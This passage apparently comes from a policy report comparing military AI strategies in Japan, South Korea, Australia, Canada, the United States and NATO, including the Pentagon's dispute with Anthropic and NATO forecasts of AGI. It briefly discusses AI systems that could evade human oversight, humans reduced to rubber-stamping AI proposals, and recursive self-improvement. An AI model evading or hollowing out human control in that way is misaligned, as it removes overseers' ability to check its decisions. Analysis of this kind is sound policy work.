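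The government planned to use the findings in a new National Security Strategy by the end of the year. An outline of the strategy lists AI and other technology among six fundamental changes in Japan's security, according to Phoenix TV's *日本计划修改《国家安全保障战略》* (2026).

### A bolder Japanese policy

On 27 November 2026, Japan's Ministry of Defense replaced its 2024 AI policy with a Defence AI Vision. In *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか 新指針ににじむ人口減少と予算への危機感*, the technology columnist Kojima (2026) writes that the 2024 policy started from individual tasks, whereas the new one aims to change how the armed forces as a whole use their strength. He thought the earlier policy's caution might have been a response to public unease, including fears that AI could run out of control.

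The ministry changed its wording on human control too. In 2024 it wrote that human involvement "must be ensured". It now says "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", according to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), which described this as stronger language. The new wording is stronger on accountability but may require less human involvement, since a commander can be responsible for a decision that software made. The Vision partly addresses this by telling staff to maintain human judgement and not to accept AI recommendations blindly. It also repeats that Japan does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons.

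The ministry also wants to be able to choose, test, improve and replace its AI systems without depending too much on one supplier. Kojima thought this would be difficult, because most Japanese companies that use AI probably rely on American models. The ministry wants to keep the essential skills in Japan while making its systems work better with American ones, but it said it was not trying to build everything domestically.

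In April 2026 the Defense Science and Technology Board's *指揮統制支援と無人アセットへのAI活用推進* (2026) recommended that Japan develop and manage its own AI system to support military command, because such a system is central to national defence decisions. The board is advisory, and its reports are not official policy. Japan began work on new command software with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in fiscal 2024, but its forces were not due to start using it until about March 2027. The American companies Anduril and Palantir had already been improving their products through trials with military units.

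The board was less worried about ordinary drones, where it found no fatal gap between Japan's technology and that of other countries. It thought the bigger problem was a lack of factories to make enough of them. Japan was further behind on drones that fly alongside fighter jets. The United States had already flown some, while Japan was still studying concepts and prototypes.

The board's second report, *AI技術進化に伴う安全保障環境の変化について* (2026), dealt more directly with advanced AI. It described three stages of development: AI that answers questions, AI that reasons, and AI agents that plan and act. It said agents were beginning to take over the whole cycle of observing a situation, interpreting it, deciding and acting. The board expected that, at the top of government, AI would propose strategic options and people would concentrate on approving them. It recommended long-term investment in this kind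 of AI.

The board described leaving people mainly to approve what AI proposes as a source of advantage, but it is also a step towards the passive form of loss of control. The board did not discuss when approval stops being a real check. A minister who has an hour to compare three options can reject them all, but will usually have to accept the system's recommendation if given only thirty seconds and no staff who have studied the alternatives.

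The board also named biological weapons among the new threats that could arise as AI speeds up scientific research. It did not say who might make them or how likely this was. On the four-step scale, this counts as naming a potentially catastrophic risk. The ministry's own policy papers concentrate instead on errors, misuse and unlawful weapons.

### South Korea

South Korea's shortage of soldiers is more severe than Japan's, because its army depends on conscripts. Its armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to roughly 450,000 in 2025, mainly because fewer young men were reaching conscription age. North Korea has more than a million troops. South Korea cannot close that gap by recruiting, and its birth rate is among the lowest in the world.

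In 2023 the defence ministry therefore proposed rebuilding the forces around AI and unmanned systems, in a plan called Defence Innovation 4.0. One obvious use is guarding the border, where soldiers now watch camera images along hundreds of kilometres of fence and most alarms come from animals or the weather. Software that filtered out the false alarms would let a smaller unit guard the same stretch, but if it mistook an infiltrator for an animal, fewer soldiers would be there to notice. In April 2024 the ministry opened a defence AI centre within the Agency for Defense Development, the state's weapons laboratory, to bring scattered research together.

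South Korea also has a general AI law of a kind that Japan's defence planners did not have to consider. The AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, imposes duties on companies whose AI could seriously affect people's lives or rights, and safety obligations on developers of models trained with exceptional amounts of computing power. It does not apply to AI that is solely for defence or national security. The Act would therefore seem to cover a frontier model sold to both banks and the army, but not a version built only for the army.

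The exemption means that the military must set its own limits. South Korea has supported international limits on military AI. Japan's Ministry of Defense credited South Korea and the Netherlands with leading REAIM, the international process on responsible military AI. Seoul hosted the second REAIM summit in September 2024, where about 60 countries supported a non-binding plan. Exempting the military from a law written for companies doesn't contradict this diplomacy, but it leaves South Koreans with fewer legal means of checking whether the military keeps the promises their diplomats have made.

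### Australia and AUKUS

Australia's pressing concern is how to watch a very large area of sea with a small force. In its 2024 National Defence Strategy, the first in a series published every two years, the government aimed to deter attacks by making it too hard for an enemy to reach the country through its northern approaches. China's rapid military build-up was the main reason. AI helps mainly by sorting data from ships, aircraft and underwater sensors.

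Much of the work takes place through AUKUS, the partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States formed in 2021. Pillar I is a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers AI and other advanced technology. In the first AUKUS AI trial, in England in April 2023, the three countries put their software on a group of drones and ground vehicles that searched for military targets together. Engineers exchanged AI models between countries and retrained them while the drones were flying.

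The partners then moved to submarine hunting. All three fly the P-8A patrol aircraft, which drops floating listening devices called sonobuoys. An operator must pick out the faint sound of a submarine from the noise of waves, whales and merchant ships. In December 2023 the three defence ministers announced that their forces would use common AI software to process sonobuoy data from each country. A recording made by an Australian crew could then help a British or American crew recognise the same submarine.

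Sharing models also spreads mistakes. If the common software consistently missed one quiet type of submarine, all three countries would miss it, whereas three separate systems might fail in different ways. NATO's aim of making all allied AI work together carries a similar risk. Japan also joined an AUKUS exercise with maritime drones in July 2025, according to the defence ministry's budget overview, *防衛力抜本的強化の進捗と予算* (2026).

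In 2021, Australian defence scientists proposed a method for ethical military AI, which they presented as research rather than government policy. The method covers who is responsible for a system, how the military governs it, whether people can trust it, whether it is lawful and whether investigators can trace its decisions. Australia adopted a policy on responsible AI for its public service in 2024 but excluded the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies, much as South Korea did in its law.

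The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service, has described AI as a tool of familiar adversaries, which is close to the Norwegian view. ASIO's head, Mike Burgess, forecast in his February 2025 annual threat assessment that AI would help spread disinformation and convincing fakes that weaken trust in institutions. He had earlier warned that AI would probably make radicalisation easier and faster. In November 2025 he said Chinese hackers had probed Australia's telephone networks and critical infrastructure.

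### Canada

Canada's defence department published its AI strategy in March 2024, four months before Japan's. The department wanted AI in use throughout the department and the armed forces by 2030, but admitted that they were not yet able to use it well because different parts of the organisation were working separately. The strategy covers new capabilities, changes in working habits, ethics and safety, training, and partnerships. The department's main worry is that Canada will be unable to operate alongside better-equipped allies. This matters especially because Canada runs its air defence jointly with the United States through the NORAD command.

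Canadian agencies name a wider range of adversaries than Japan does. In its latest two-year threat assessment, published in October 2024, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which has a similar role to Britain's NCSC, judged China to be the most sophisticated and active state threat to Canada in cyberspace. It also expected AI to lower the barriers to hacking and increase the quality and scale of attacks. In its public report for 2024, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) named China, India, Russia, Iran and Pakistan as the main states behind foreign interference and espionage. India's place on the list reflects Canada's accusation that Indian agents were involved in the killing of a Sikh activist in British Columbia in 2023, a case in which AI played no known part.

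The papers of the four countries compare as follows:

| | Japan | South Korea | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main use of AI | Faster decisions with fewer people | Making up for missing soldiers | Watching a large area with allies | Keeping up with allies |
| Notable limit or gap | Cancels lethal weapons that need no human | AI law exempts defence | Public-service AI policy exempts defence | Ethics and safety are part of the strategy |
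| Most pressing adversary | China and North Korea | North Korea | China | China and Russia |
| Catastrophic risk | Advisers named biological weapons | Named in civilian declarations | Named in civilian declarations | Named in civilian declarations |

### What the regional pressures explain

Japan and South Korea have shrinking populations, which helps to explain why both emphasise AI for drones, logistics and surveillance, where software can replace people. Population decline explains less about how urgently they want it. Britain's defence ministry was just as impatient in its June 2026 letter to staff, but its argument was about speed. Canada's forces were also thousands short of their authorised strength in 2024, even though the country's population was growing, because the military struggled to recruit and train enough people.

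Japan offers a better test because its policy changed while its population trend stayed the same. In July 2024 the ministry wanted to try AI on well-defined problems, and by November 2026 it wanted to reorganise its forces around AI. In the intervening period, officials had watched the fighting in Ukraine and Iran, and AI had become far more capable. These developments explain the policy change much better than the population trend does.

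Japan's dangerous neighbours explain its weapons better than they explain its rules on autonomous weapons. SHIELD makes sense for a country with thousands of islands and Chinese ships nearby. Fear of China would also give Japan reason to allow weapons that choose and attack targets alone, but it has kept its promise not to build them, and its reviewers must cancel any such project. The promise may not restrict Japan much, since the ministry rejects only lethal weapons that work with no human involvement. An officer who sets a drone's search area and launches it is involved, even if the drone then chooses and attacks the target alone.

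Japan's dependence on the United States pushes it to match American speed and borrow American testing tools, but also makes Japanese officials want to be able to leave a supplier that lets them down. Japan's response to Washington's retreat from shared principles will show how much of its caution was its own. The ministry wrote in 2025 that it would reconsider its rule on autonomous weapons if international discussions produced new ideas that Japan thought it should follow. If it keeps the rule while American policy becomes more permissive, the rule probably reflects Japanese convictions as well as alliance habits.

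NATO's papers and the Norwegian and Estonian assessments also contain little about catastrophic risk, so none of these pressures explains why the four countries' defence papers do too. The four governments know about the subject. At Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, all of them signed a declaration that warned of possible catastrophic harm. At a civilian summit in Seoul in May 2024, their ministers also recognised that severe risks could come from AI systems able to evade human oversight. By the end of 2025, each had set up or announced a civilian institute to study AI safety.

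The more likely explanation is that ministries divide the work. Diplomats and science officials deal with AI that might escape control, while defence officials deal with China, North Korea and recruitment. This is sensible as long as the two groups talk to each other. Britain divided the work in much the same way until MI5 announced its AI Threat Assessment Centre in October 2026.

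## The United States: speed, leadership and the dispute over common rules

The US government wants much the same military AI as its allies, but it is more willing to accept mistakes to get it sooner. Until 2024 it led the effort to write common rules for such systems. Since then it has declined to sign the newest international text on military AI, and it has taken coercive steps against Anthropic, an American supplier that insisted on its own limits. But American officials disagree with one another about the dangers, and their rules on testing and human judgement are closer to NATO's than their language suggests.

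### The case for speed

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, presented AI as a race that the United States had to win and urged the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively. On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued a strategy to carry this out. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" because "speed wins". Annett and Giordano, who write for the National Defense University, report that the department's research chief, Emil Michael, has argued that it used too little AI in the past.

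The American argument starts with China. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published its yearly threat assessment in March (*DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that the assessment called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor". The assessment also noted that armed forces were already using AI in combat.

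If China is close behind, slow approval can cancel an American lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and one of them releases a model in January that the Pentagon takes a year to approve. A Chinese company matches the model in July, and the Chinese army has the equivalent in August, five months before American soldiers get the original. The real gap may be no larger than six months, since British testers put open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, about four to six months behind the frontier. Hegseth therefore wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for buying them. The example assumes that the Chinese army adopts AI quickly, which is hard for outsiders to check.

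Early adopters may also learn faster. Hegseth wants operators to try new systems, report problems within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". A force that starts a year earlier has an extra year of experience of what works, which a rival cannot buy from a software company.

Delay can also lead to deaths, so deploying an imperfect system is sometimes clearly better than waiting. For example, a base's current software might detect 70 of every 100 attacking drones, while a new version would detect 90. If officials held back the new version for a year to study its remaining errors, 20 more of every 100 drones would go undetected during that year.

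The example depends on already knowing how often each version fails. If the new software also sometimes mistook friendly helicopters for drones, someone would have to test it to find out, and should do so before connecting it to a gun. Fast updates also spread errors quickly. Hegseth wants three million military and civilian staff to have access to leading models, so a flaw in one of them could reach much of the department within a month. He ordered officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but he did not ask for a separate count of errors or accidents.

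Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define "alignment", which AI researchers use for whether a system does what people intend and managers use for agreement between offices. If he meant it as researchers do, he accepted the risk that AI systems will not do what people intend because he judged the risk of moving too slowly to be greater. He did not estimate either risk.

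The department has since reorganised around the same idea. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

President Trump extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden administration memorandum and directed agencies to make frontier models widely available "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called it a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

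The memorandum also sets safety requirements. AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. Trump gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods and a strategy for managing AI risks, and the same 120 days to speed up procurement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also promised controllable systems and clear lines of accountability.

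Critics doubted that these promises would restrain anyone. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the critics are right, because part of the guidance is in a classified annex and agencies need to publish the testing methods only "where appropriate".

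Neither Hegseth's strategy nor the memorandum mentions AGI, catastrophic risk or loss of control. The memorandum does tell agencies to prioritise research on controllability, but it gives no reason to think control might be difficult to keep. Neither document mentions NATO, and each has only one sentence about allies.

### Mixed messages from Washington

Trump's public statements on AI risk changed several times in autumn 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. According to the Washington Examiner, he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Clayton's role is unusually broad for an intelligence chief, as he would also lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief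 tapped as White House AI czar*).

Trump had earlier dismissed the danger of AI, but in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

The task force's name is a poor guide to its purpose. Croxton (2026) explained in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump had started using "super intelligence" as a new label for AI in general, although the phrase originally meant something else. An allied analyst who searched American speeches for the phrase would therefore find it often, but usually with no discussion of machines that surpass people.

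At the end of June, John Ratcliffe, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), called the most advanced models "digital nuclear weapons", according to AFP's *Chefe da CIA define modelos mais avançados de IA como 'armas nucleares digitais'* (2026). DiMolfetta's *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026) reports that, at about the same time, he said the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach", because none exists. He promised to take "smart risks" and correct course when necessary.

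On 5 December, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, he responded to a warning that day from Metreweli, the MI6 chief, that AI's abilities could outgrow human control. AI was "like any technology", he said, and people needed to make sure it was "properly directed for the right things", according to Gulf News. He emphasised its promise for research on disease and for food and water security. His answer depends on people being able to direct AI, which Metreweli had questioned. It is also hard to reconcile with his remark in June, since few people would describe a nuclear weapon as like any other technology.

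Other parts of the government have been more cautious. The Action Plan itself acknowledged that researchers poorly understand the inner workings of frontier models, which makes the models harder to use where lives are at stake. It proposed a research programme on interpreting and controlling them. American cyber officials signed the Five Eyes warning in June.

A Senate panel approved rules for AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the annual defence bill would turn some of the Pentagon's testing procedures for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the department to report incidents to Congress. "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm," said Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the provisions. The bill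 calls for human judgement but does not specify what that would involve.

### How the United States led on common rules

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO's six principles of 2021 follow them closely.

Three years later, the United States tried to spread similar rules beyond the alliance by launching the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. Governments that endorse the declaration promise, among other things, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, to test systems throughout their life cycles and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The declaration is not legally binding, but it gave allied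 officials a shared American text to cite.

The Hague meeting was also the first summit of REAIM, a separate process that the Netherlands and South Korea lead. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, compares support for the three summits' texts. The later figures for the last summit come from *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) and the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), which lists the governments that have signed so far.

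| Summit | Governments that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending on the day; 45 later | No | No |

All three texts are voluntary. Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher who advised on the third text, told Waldersee that its more concrete policies made some governments uncomfortable. Several delegates also said that tension between Washington and Europe had made countries hesitate to sign joint agreements.

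The Spanish list includes 24 of NATO's 32 members, among them Britain and Canada, as well as Japan, South Korea and Australia. The United States is missing, but so are seven of its NATO allies: Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Four of these allies border Russia, so fear of falling behind in a war may have influenced them, but Norway and Finland also border Russia and both signed.

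The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma". Each country would be safer if all of them accepted limits, but each fears being the only one to do so. European governments have shown the same reluctance about their own nuclear weapons. The A Coruña text left out an expert commission's proposal for a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. When the UN General Assembly voted in 2025 on a resolution about AI and nuclear weapons, every nuclear-armed state, including Britain and France, opposed it or abstained, according to RSIS.

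The A Coruña text, REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), also warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it, and gives AGI and "even Artificial Superintelligence" as examples. The public summaries of NATO's AI strategy contain no such warning, but three quarters of NATO's members have endorsed this military document, which names AGI as a possible danger. They did not say when AGI might arrive or what they would do about it.

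### The Pentagon and Anthropic

While the allies were discussing limits in Spain, the Pentagon was trying to remove some limits from its own contracts. Hegseth's January strategy called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days to add the words "any lawful use" to every contract for AI services.

Anthropic refused because it wanted to keep two safeguards, one against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and the other against their use for mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March the Pentagon responded with coercive measures that Arms Control Today calls unprecedented against a prominent American technology company. Hegseth labelled Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, a designation meant mainly for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic went to court.

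The company argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person. The Pentagon said it had no plans for the two uses in question, but that the law, rather than a supplier, should set the limits. The Pentagon's argument has some force. A general who relies on a model to plan an operation cannot have a company withdraw it midway because its managers disapprove, and voters cannot remove a software firm's board as they can a government.

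But "any lawful use" restrains the military only as much as the law does. The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Anthropic's safeguard on autonomous weapons was therefore stricter than the government's own rule. The Pentagon could also buy from another company, and it did reach an agreement with OpenAI, so it is harder to see why it needed to punish Anthropic. By the summer, the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, was testing Anthropic's Mythos for its own use.

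Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy in June. His memorandum requires that no company be able to block, disable or weaken an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The policy protects soldiers if a supplier changes its mind, but a developer may be the first to notice that its model is dangerous. If the developer can no longer switch the model off unilaterally, military staff need the means and knowledge to do so.

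### American and NATO wording compared

The NATO column below comes from the public summaries of NATO's AI strategies, except for the 24-month target, which comes from its Rapid Adoption Action Plan.

| | United States | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | "Speed wins"; newest models in use within 30 days of release | Use generative AI "as soon as possible", where applicable; new technology in service within 24 months "in general" |
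| Human judgement | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |
| Safety testing | "Rigorous" checks and "realistic" tests for autonomous weapons; testing also listed among "blockers" | Alliance-wide testing of whether AI is safe and meets the six principles |

Both want to move fast, but only Hegseth says openly that delay is the greater risk. The 30-day and 24-month targets are not directly comparable because the first covers updates to AI models and the second covers all kinds of military technology.

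The American and NATO wording on human judgement is nearly identical. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, lists both phrases alongside Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement", and all three rely on the word "appropriate". The American phrase comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides, and the same complaint applies to NATO. An American commander who releases a swarm of drones over a wide area and a European one who approves each attack could both say that they had met their standard.

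It is also unclear which systems the standard covers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system, along with the drone that delivers the explosive. If the rules cover only the drone, a person may appear to be in charge when software has already made the important choices. Just Security adds that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", so two governments could agree to the same wording but apply it to different weapons.

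The American texts conflict on testing. The 2023 directive requires thorough tests of autonomous weapons, and the June memorandum requires testing of AI across the national security agencies. Yet Hegseth's list of obstacles to remove includes "test and evaluation and certification". He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Since many of the Pentagon's testing rules are department policy, the board could probably waive some of them. The bill in Congress would matter because the board cannot waive a procedure set by law.

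Trump also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by early September, within 90 days of the June memorandum, and to review it every year after that. The two columns of the table would stay fairly close if the new version kept both the sentence on human judgement and the testing requirements, but weakening either would make the rules differ as well as the language.

### A gap in tone or in practice?

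ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, sees a deep division between the United States and Europe. It argues that the United States "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI strategy and now gives priority to speed, while Europeans care more about introducing AI safely and accountably. It adds that European governments assumed the AI-enabled weapons they bought from America would comply with the agreed principles. If they can no longer assume this, they will have to test the weapons themselves or write the principles into their contracts.

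There is also good evidence for the opposite view, that the gap is mostly one of tone. NATO bought Maven in six months without competing bids and has published no certification standard for AI. Britain's defence ministry wants frontier models on its secret networks "as soon as possible". It might be hard to tell from purchases alone which of these organisations is supposed to be more cautious. Meanwhile, American policy still requires testing and human judgement, and the new American memorandum defines reliability and controllability more exactly than NATO's public texts do.

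The tone still has some practical effects. Officials who hear that testing is a "blocker" will be more willing to ask for a waiver, and the Pentagon has set up a board to grant them. NATO has no publicly known equivalent, and it has not demanded that its suppliers give up their own limits on use. Most allies also signed at A Coruña, while Washington did not. The two sides therefore do differ in practice, but considerably less than their rhetoric suggests.

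The remaining disagreement is largely about fact. Hegseth treats safety checks as a cause of delay, while Brekelmans thinks rapid progress makes work on responsible use more urgent and that "the two go hand-in-hand". If tests mostly catch faults that would otherwise stop a system from working in the field, they save time overall, and a country that tests is at no disadvantage against a rival that doesn't. The prisoner's dilemma would then largely disappear for testing, but it would remain for limits on what weapons may do.

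Some evidence suggests that other obstacles matter more. British MPs traced their defence ministry's slow adoption of AI largely to problems such as procurement and poor data. Hegseth's own list of obstacles includes data sharing, contracting and hiring as well as testing. Neither source measured how much delay each obstacle caused.

The Pentagon could find out by recording how many weeks each of its main AI projects spends on testing, contracts and security approval. It already collects monthly figures on how fast these projects move. It could also compare how often projects that received waivers failed in use with how often similar projects without waivers did. This comparison could mislead, because managers may seek waivers for the simplest systems. If testing took up most of the time and rarely found a serious fault, Hegseth's view would look right, at least for those kinds of system.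 If contracts caused most of the delay and the waived projects failed more often, the Pentagon could move faster without cutting its tests.

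## Is general AI within the planning horizon? What foresight reports say

Since 2020, NATO's scientists have published three reports on the technology they expect over the following 20 years. The chapters on AI contain at most a few lines about AGI. In 2020 the scientists thought it unlikely to arrive by 2040, and in 2025 they gave no date. Some researchers outside government think it could arrive before 2040, or even before 2030. The date matters to force planners because many of the ships and aircraft that allied governments are ordering now will still be in service then.

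### What NATO's scientists wrote about AGI

*Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* (Reding and Eaton, 2020) contains the oldest and most definite passage. It defined AGI as "human-level generalised intelligent behaviour" and called it unlikely within 20 years. It said that AGI was still a very difficult "or perhaps even chimeric goal" after 60 years of research. It also reported early signs that AI research was reaching a plateau, and noted other writers' concerns about an "AI winter", a period of slow progress and disappointment. About two months later, OpenAI described GPT-3, the language model from which ChatGPT later developed.

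NATO's scientists called human-level AI by 2040 "unlikely", but they were not using the British probability yardstick, on which that word means roughly a three in ten chance.

In *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043*, Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues (2023) gave no probability for general AI. They listed AGI among the keywords for AI and wrote that brain-inspired chips would put both allied and hostile forces on a "path toward General AI". They said this raised "attendant concerns about the long-term implications" but did not describe them. They still thought another AI winter might come in five to ten years.

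They also wrote twelve "conjecture cards" on AI, short vignettes meant to start a discussion or supply material for a game. In one, "General AI has been achieved, with AI surpassing the capabilities of humanity", which is closer to superintelligence than to AGI. None of the nine AI cards in the 2020 edition went that far.

The NATO Science & Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, released on 9 April 2025, mentions AGI in one sentence. The organisation expected generative AI to transform scientific research and added that the effects of AGI, if anyone develops it, "will be even more revolutionary". It repeated outside forecasts for other technologies, including one that reliable quantum computing would be available by 2029, but gave none for AGI. The second volume is classified and may include more on AGI.

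| Report | Date or probability for AGI | Where AGI appears | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reding and Eaton, 2020 | Unlikely within 20 years | Review of the state of AI research | Assessed, in two sentences |
| Reding and colleagues, 2023 | None | Keywords, a remark on new chips and one vignette | Named |
| NATO Science & Technology Organization, 2025 | None | A passage on scientific research | Named |

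NATO's scientists became less specific about AGI while AI was becoming more capable. This is probably partly because the 2025 report is a short paper for senior leaders, whereas the earlier ones had long technical appendices. Giving no date may also have been more honest than the 2020 forecast. None of the three reports represents NATO's official opinion, and the public summaries of the alliance's AI strategy do not mention AGI.

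The 2020 and 2023 reports also list "using AI to bootstrap the development of AI" among the ways AI would cause disruption. This resembles the recursive self-improvement that the head of MI6 called imminent in December 2026. NATO's scientists listed the idea among advances in computing, along with database design, and did not discuss how far it might go.

### Foresight elsewhere in the alliance

Allied Command Transformation has two main foresight papers, the Strategic Foresight Analysis and the Future Operating Environment. At its 2025 foresight conference, Lieutenant General Nielsen of the NATO Defense College offered three considerations for predicting future warfare (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2026). One was the timeline of new technology, which forecasters dispute in the case of AGI.

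The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) extends further into the future than NATO's reports, to 2055, and like them does not represent official policy. Its 22 main trends include societies and economies becoming "increasingly automated and artificial intelligence-dependent", but not the arrival of AGI. A country could depend heavily on AI that never becomes general, so planners cannot tell from this trend which kind of AI to expect.

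The UK Ministry of Defence has five scenarios for the future world order. In one, Russia wins the war in Ukraine and China rises to global dominance, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK explores possible future where Russia wins, China leads* (2024). The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* sets out five separate scenarios for AI itself. Officials want every department to use them as a shared baseline for long-term planning, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. But 2030 is too soon for most defence planning, and the Ministry of Defence scenarios, which look far enough ahead, do not concentrate on AI.

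The main finding of *AI National Security Scenarios*, a Canadian think tank's workshop report, is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. This is not Canadian government policy, and the workshop participants may not all have agreed with it.

### How the methods treat a sudden change

For the 2023 edition, Reding and colleagues collected more than 4,000 articles, books and reports, surveyed the experts in NATO's research network and ran games about future technology. They also used a computer model to search millions of scientific papers in English. These methods are better suited to a technology that moves gradually from the laboratory to the field, such as a new type of radar, than to AGI.

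The search of scientific papers mostly reflects what researchers were doing a year or more earlier, and AI companies often don't publish their most important work. The resulting word cloud for AI includes "convolutional", "lstm" and "covid", but not "language" or "transformer", the design behind ChatGPT. The scientists did list transformers in their text, but the model did little to help them see which line of research was about to matter most.

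NATO's scientists also grade each technology on a nine-step scale of readiness, from basic principles to proven use on real missions. Engineers can grade a radar by whether it has worked in the laboratory or at sea, but nobody can grade AGI without first agreeing what would count as a working example. In the 2023 survey, experts put "Advanced AI" at steps three to four and expected it in 2035 or later, but that category covers new AI methods in general, so the estimate is not a forecast of AGI.

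A survey's median answer can hide disagreement among experts. Wilton Park's *Science and technology trends*, an account of a NATO futures workshop, describes the scientist's job as giving "a best estimate" of when each capability will mature. Suppose 12 of 20 experts expect AGI in 2060 and the other 8 expect it in 2032. The median is 2060, beyond the range of a 20-year report, so an editor might reasonably leave AGI out even though two fifths of the experts expect it within six years.

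The rules for choosing subjects can have the same effect. Reding and Eaton looked for technologies that were "likely to be realised" at a reasonable cost within 20 years. This criterion keeps a report to a manageable length, but it also excludes improbable developments that would be enormously important if they happened.

Scenarios avoid this problem because they do not have to be likely. The UK Ministry of Defence starts from the premise that "predicting the future is impossible", and recent events support it. When the ministry published the previous edition in 2018, many people thought the world economy was too interdependent for states to risk war. Within five years there had been a pandemic and a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. France's armed forces ministry has hired science-fiction writers to imagine threats between 2030 and 2060. NATO's card on general AI is also a scenario, but it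 is only one sentence long. To use it, planners would have to decide who has the AI, what it costs to run and what it still cannot do.

Whom the forecasters consult may also matter. For its 2025 report, the NATO Science & Technology Organization thanked defence laboratories, think tanks, the arms company Leonardo and the Belgian branch of the accountancy firm PwC, among others, but did not name any developer of frontier models. Developers have an interest in making their technology sound important, but they also see new models months before anyone else.

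### The dates compared

Forecasts of AGI differ by more than 20 years, partly because forecasters define it differently. *Exploring the Future Operating Environment 2035-50* (2024), from the American think tank SCSP, took its dates from websites that combine many people's predictions. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) relied on expert judgement and trends in AI performance.

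The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Respondents had to assume that the milestone would be reached this century.

| Forecast | What the AI can do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Reding and Eaton, 2020 | Show human-level general intelligence | Unlikely by 2040 |
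| SCSP, 2024 | Reach the 75th percentile of human abilities ("weak AGI") | 2027 |
| SCSP, 2024 | Outperform people in all cognitive tasks | Before the end of 2029 |
| Negele and colleagues, 2025 | Match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work | Plausibly 2030 to 2040, or earlier |
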